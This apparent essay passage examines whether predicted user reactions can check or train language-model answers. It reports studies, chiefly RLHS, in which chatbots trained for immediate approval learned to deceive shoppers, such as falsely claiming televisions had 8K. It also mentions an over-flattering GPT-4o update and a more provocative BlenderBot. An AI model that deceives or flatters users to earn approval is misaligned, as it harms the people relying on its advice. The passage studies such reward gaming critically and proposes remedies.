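Flattery makes the user feel better about an answer, while manipulation changes what the user believes in order to get approval. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, showed how easily training can produce manipulation. They trained chatbots to advise shoppers who couldn't see all of a product's features. A language model played the shopper, chose what to buy and indicated which of two conversations it preferred. As training continued, satisfaction rose but the real value of the purchases fell. One chatbot told a customer who needed 8K resolution that two of the televisions had it, when none did.

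This is close to a direct test of the danger, because a simulated user gave the approval. Liang and colleagues cite Williams and colleagues (2024), who studied training with user feedback, as one recent example of language models earning rewards in unintended ways. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, because the model had become too flattering.

As a remedy, Liang and colleagues propose hindsight simulation, which collects the rating later. After the simulated shopper buys something, another model simulates the outcome, such as discovering that the television isn't 8K, and the shopper then rates the conversation. The model that simulates the outcome shouldn't rely on what the chatbot said. If it accepted the chatbot's false claim that the television has 8K, it would simulate a happy customer, and the chatbot would again get a high rating for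 the lie.

They then tested both kinds of chatbot on 200 people, who made pretend purchases and rated the service from 1 to 5 before and after learning whether the product met their needs. Value is −1 for a product that doesn't meet the person's needs and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it is the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
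| --- | --- | --- |
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average value | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Users who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

The first row is the most worrying for anyone who wants to check answers by predicting the user's reaction. People were about equally satisfied with both chatbots at the time, so even perfect predictions of their immediate ratings would not have distinguished the harmful chatbot from the helpful one.

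Hindsight works well in a shop because a list of features shows whether the television has 8K, but predicting whether a landlord will return a deposit requires knowledge of the law and of the landlord. If the model that simulates the outcome has the same false belief about the law as the writer, it will predict that a bad letter will succeed. Liang and colleagues used hindsight only in training, so their results don't show how well it would work as a check before each answer.

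Another reply is to use predicted reactions to decide what to fix, without rewarding approval itself. Zeng and colleagues partly do this, since they reward completing the task and don't directly reward pleasing the user. In use, though, their system stops revising when the predicted reply sounds satisfied, without checking whether the answer is right. It would be safer to have a verifier reject wrong drafts first and use the predicted replies only to choose among the rest. In the tenant's case, the verifier would check the law and reject draft A before the system compared predicted replies.

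Running the loop only before each answer is probably less harmful than training on predicted approval, but it doesn't remove the problem. BlenderBot became more provocative even when the system only picked from 20 candidates.

### What a predicted reader can tell us about coherence

For judging coherence, predicted replies are most useful for checking that an output serves its purpose, as with the traveller's "I said cheap". They can also reveal gaps, as when the predicted reply is "what does δ stand for?" or "how do I get from Rome to Paris?" Ordinary readers notice and mention such problems, so a simulator trained on real conversations can learn to predict these replies.

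Invalid reasoning is different, because many readers don't notice it. If someone asks for a proof they couldn't have written, the most likely response to a fluent but invalid one may be "thank you". Naous and colleagues deliberately left judgements that a user couldn't realistically make, such as noticing these errors, out of their simulators' training data. This makes the simulators more realistic as users but less useful for checking proofs.

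Suh and colleagues' results fit this account. In creative writing, the assistant trained with the realistic simulator met 12.9 percentage points more of the requirements than the one trained with the role-playing simulator, but the two didn't differ significantly in mathematics or coding. Its answers were clearer and more specific than the untrained assistant's, but its numerical accuracy and the correctness of its code weren't significantly better.

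Zeng and colleagues did improve mathematics scores by training on predicted replies, but their simulated user had reference information for each problem and objected when the answer was wrong. The assistant was learning to predict the reactions of a user who, much like a verifier, could tell whether the work was right. The assistant's predictions also matched the actual replies less closely in mathematics than in coding or writing. Zeng and colleagues suggest this is because an objection to one particular step in a long solution is harder to anticipate.

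A developer could have a model simulate a more demanding reader, such as a referee who looks for the first invalid step in a proof. This would help with reasoning only as far as the model can find that step itself, a limit that applies to any language-model verifier. The model's ability to check the proof would then matter more than which reader it simulates.

None of these experiments tested very long outputs. Zeng and colleagues limited each draft to 2,048 tokens or fewer, about the length of a short essay. A user given a 100-page report might reply after reading only the summary and miss a contradiction on page 70. A simulator that accurately predicted this user's reply would not reveal the contradiction.
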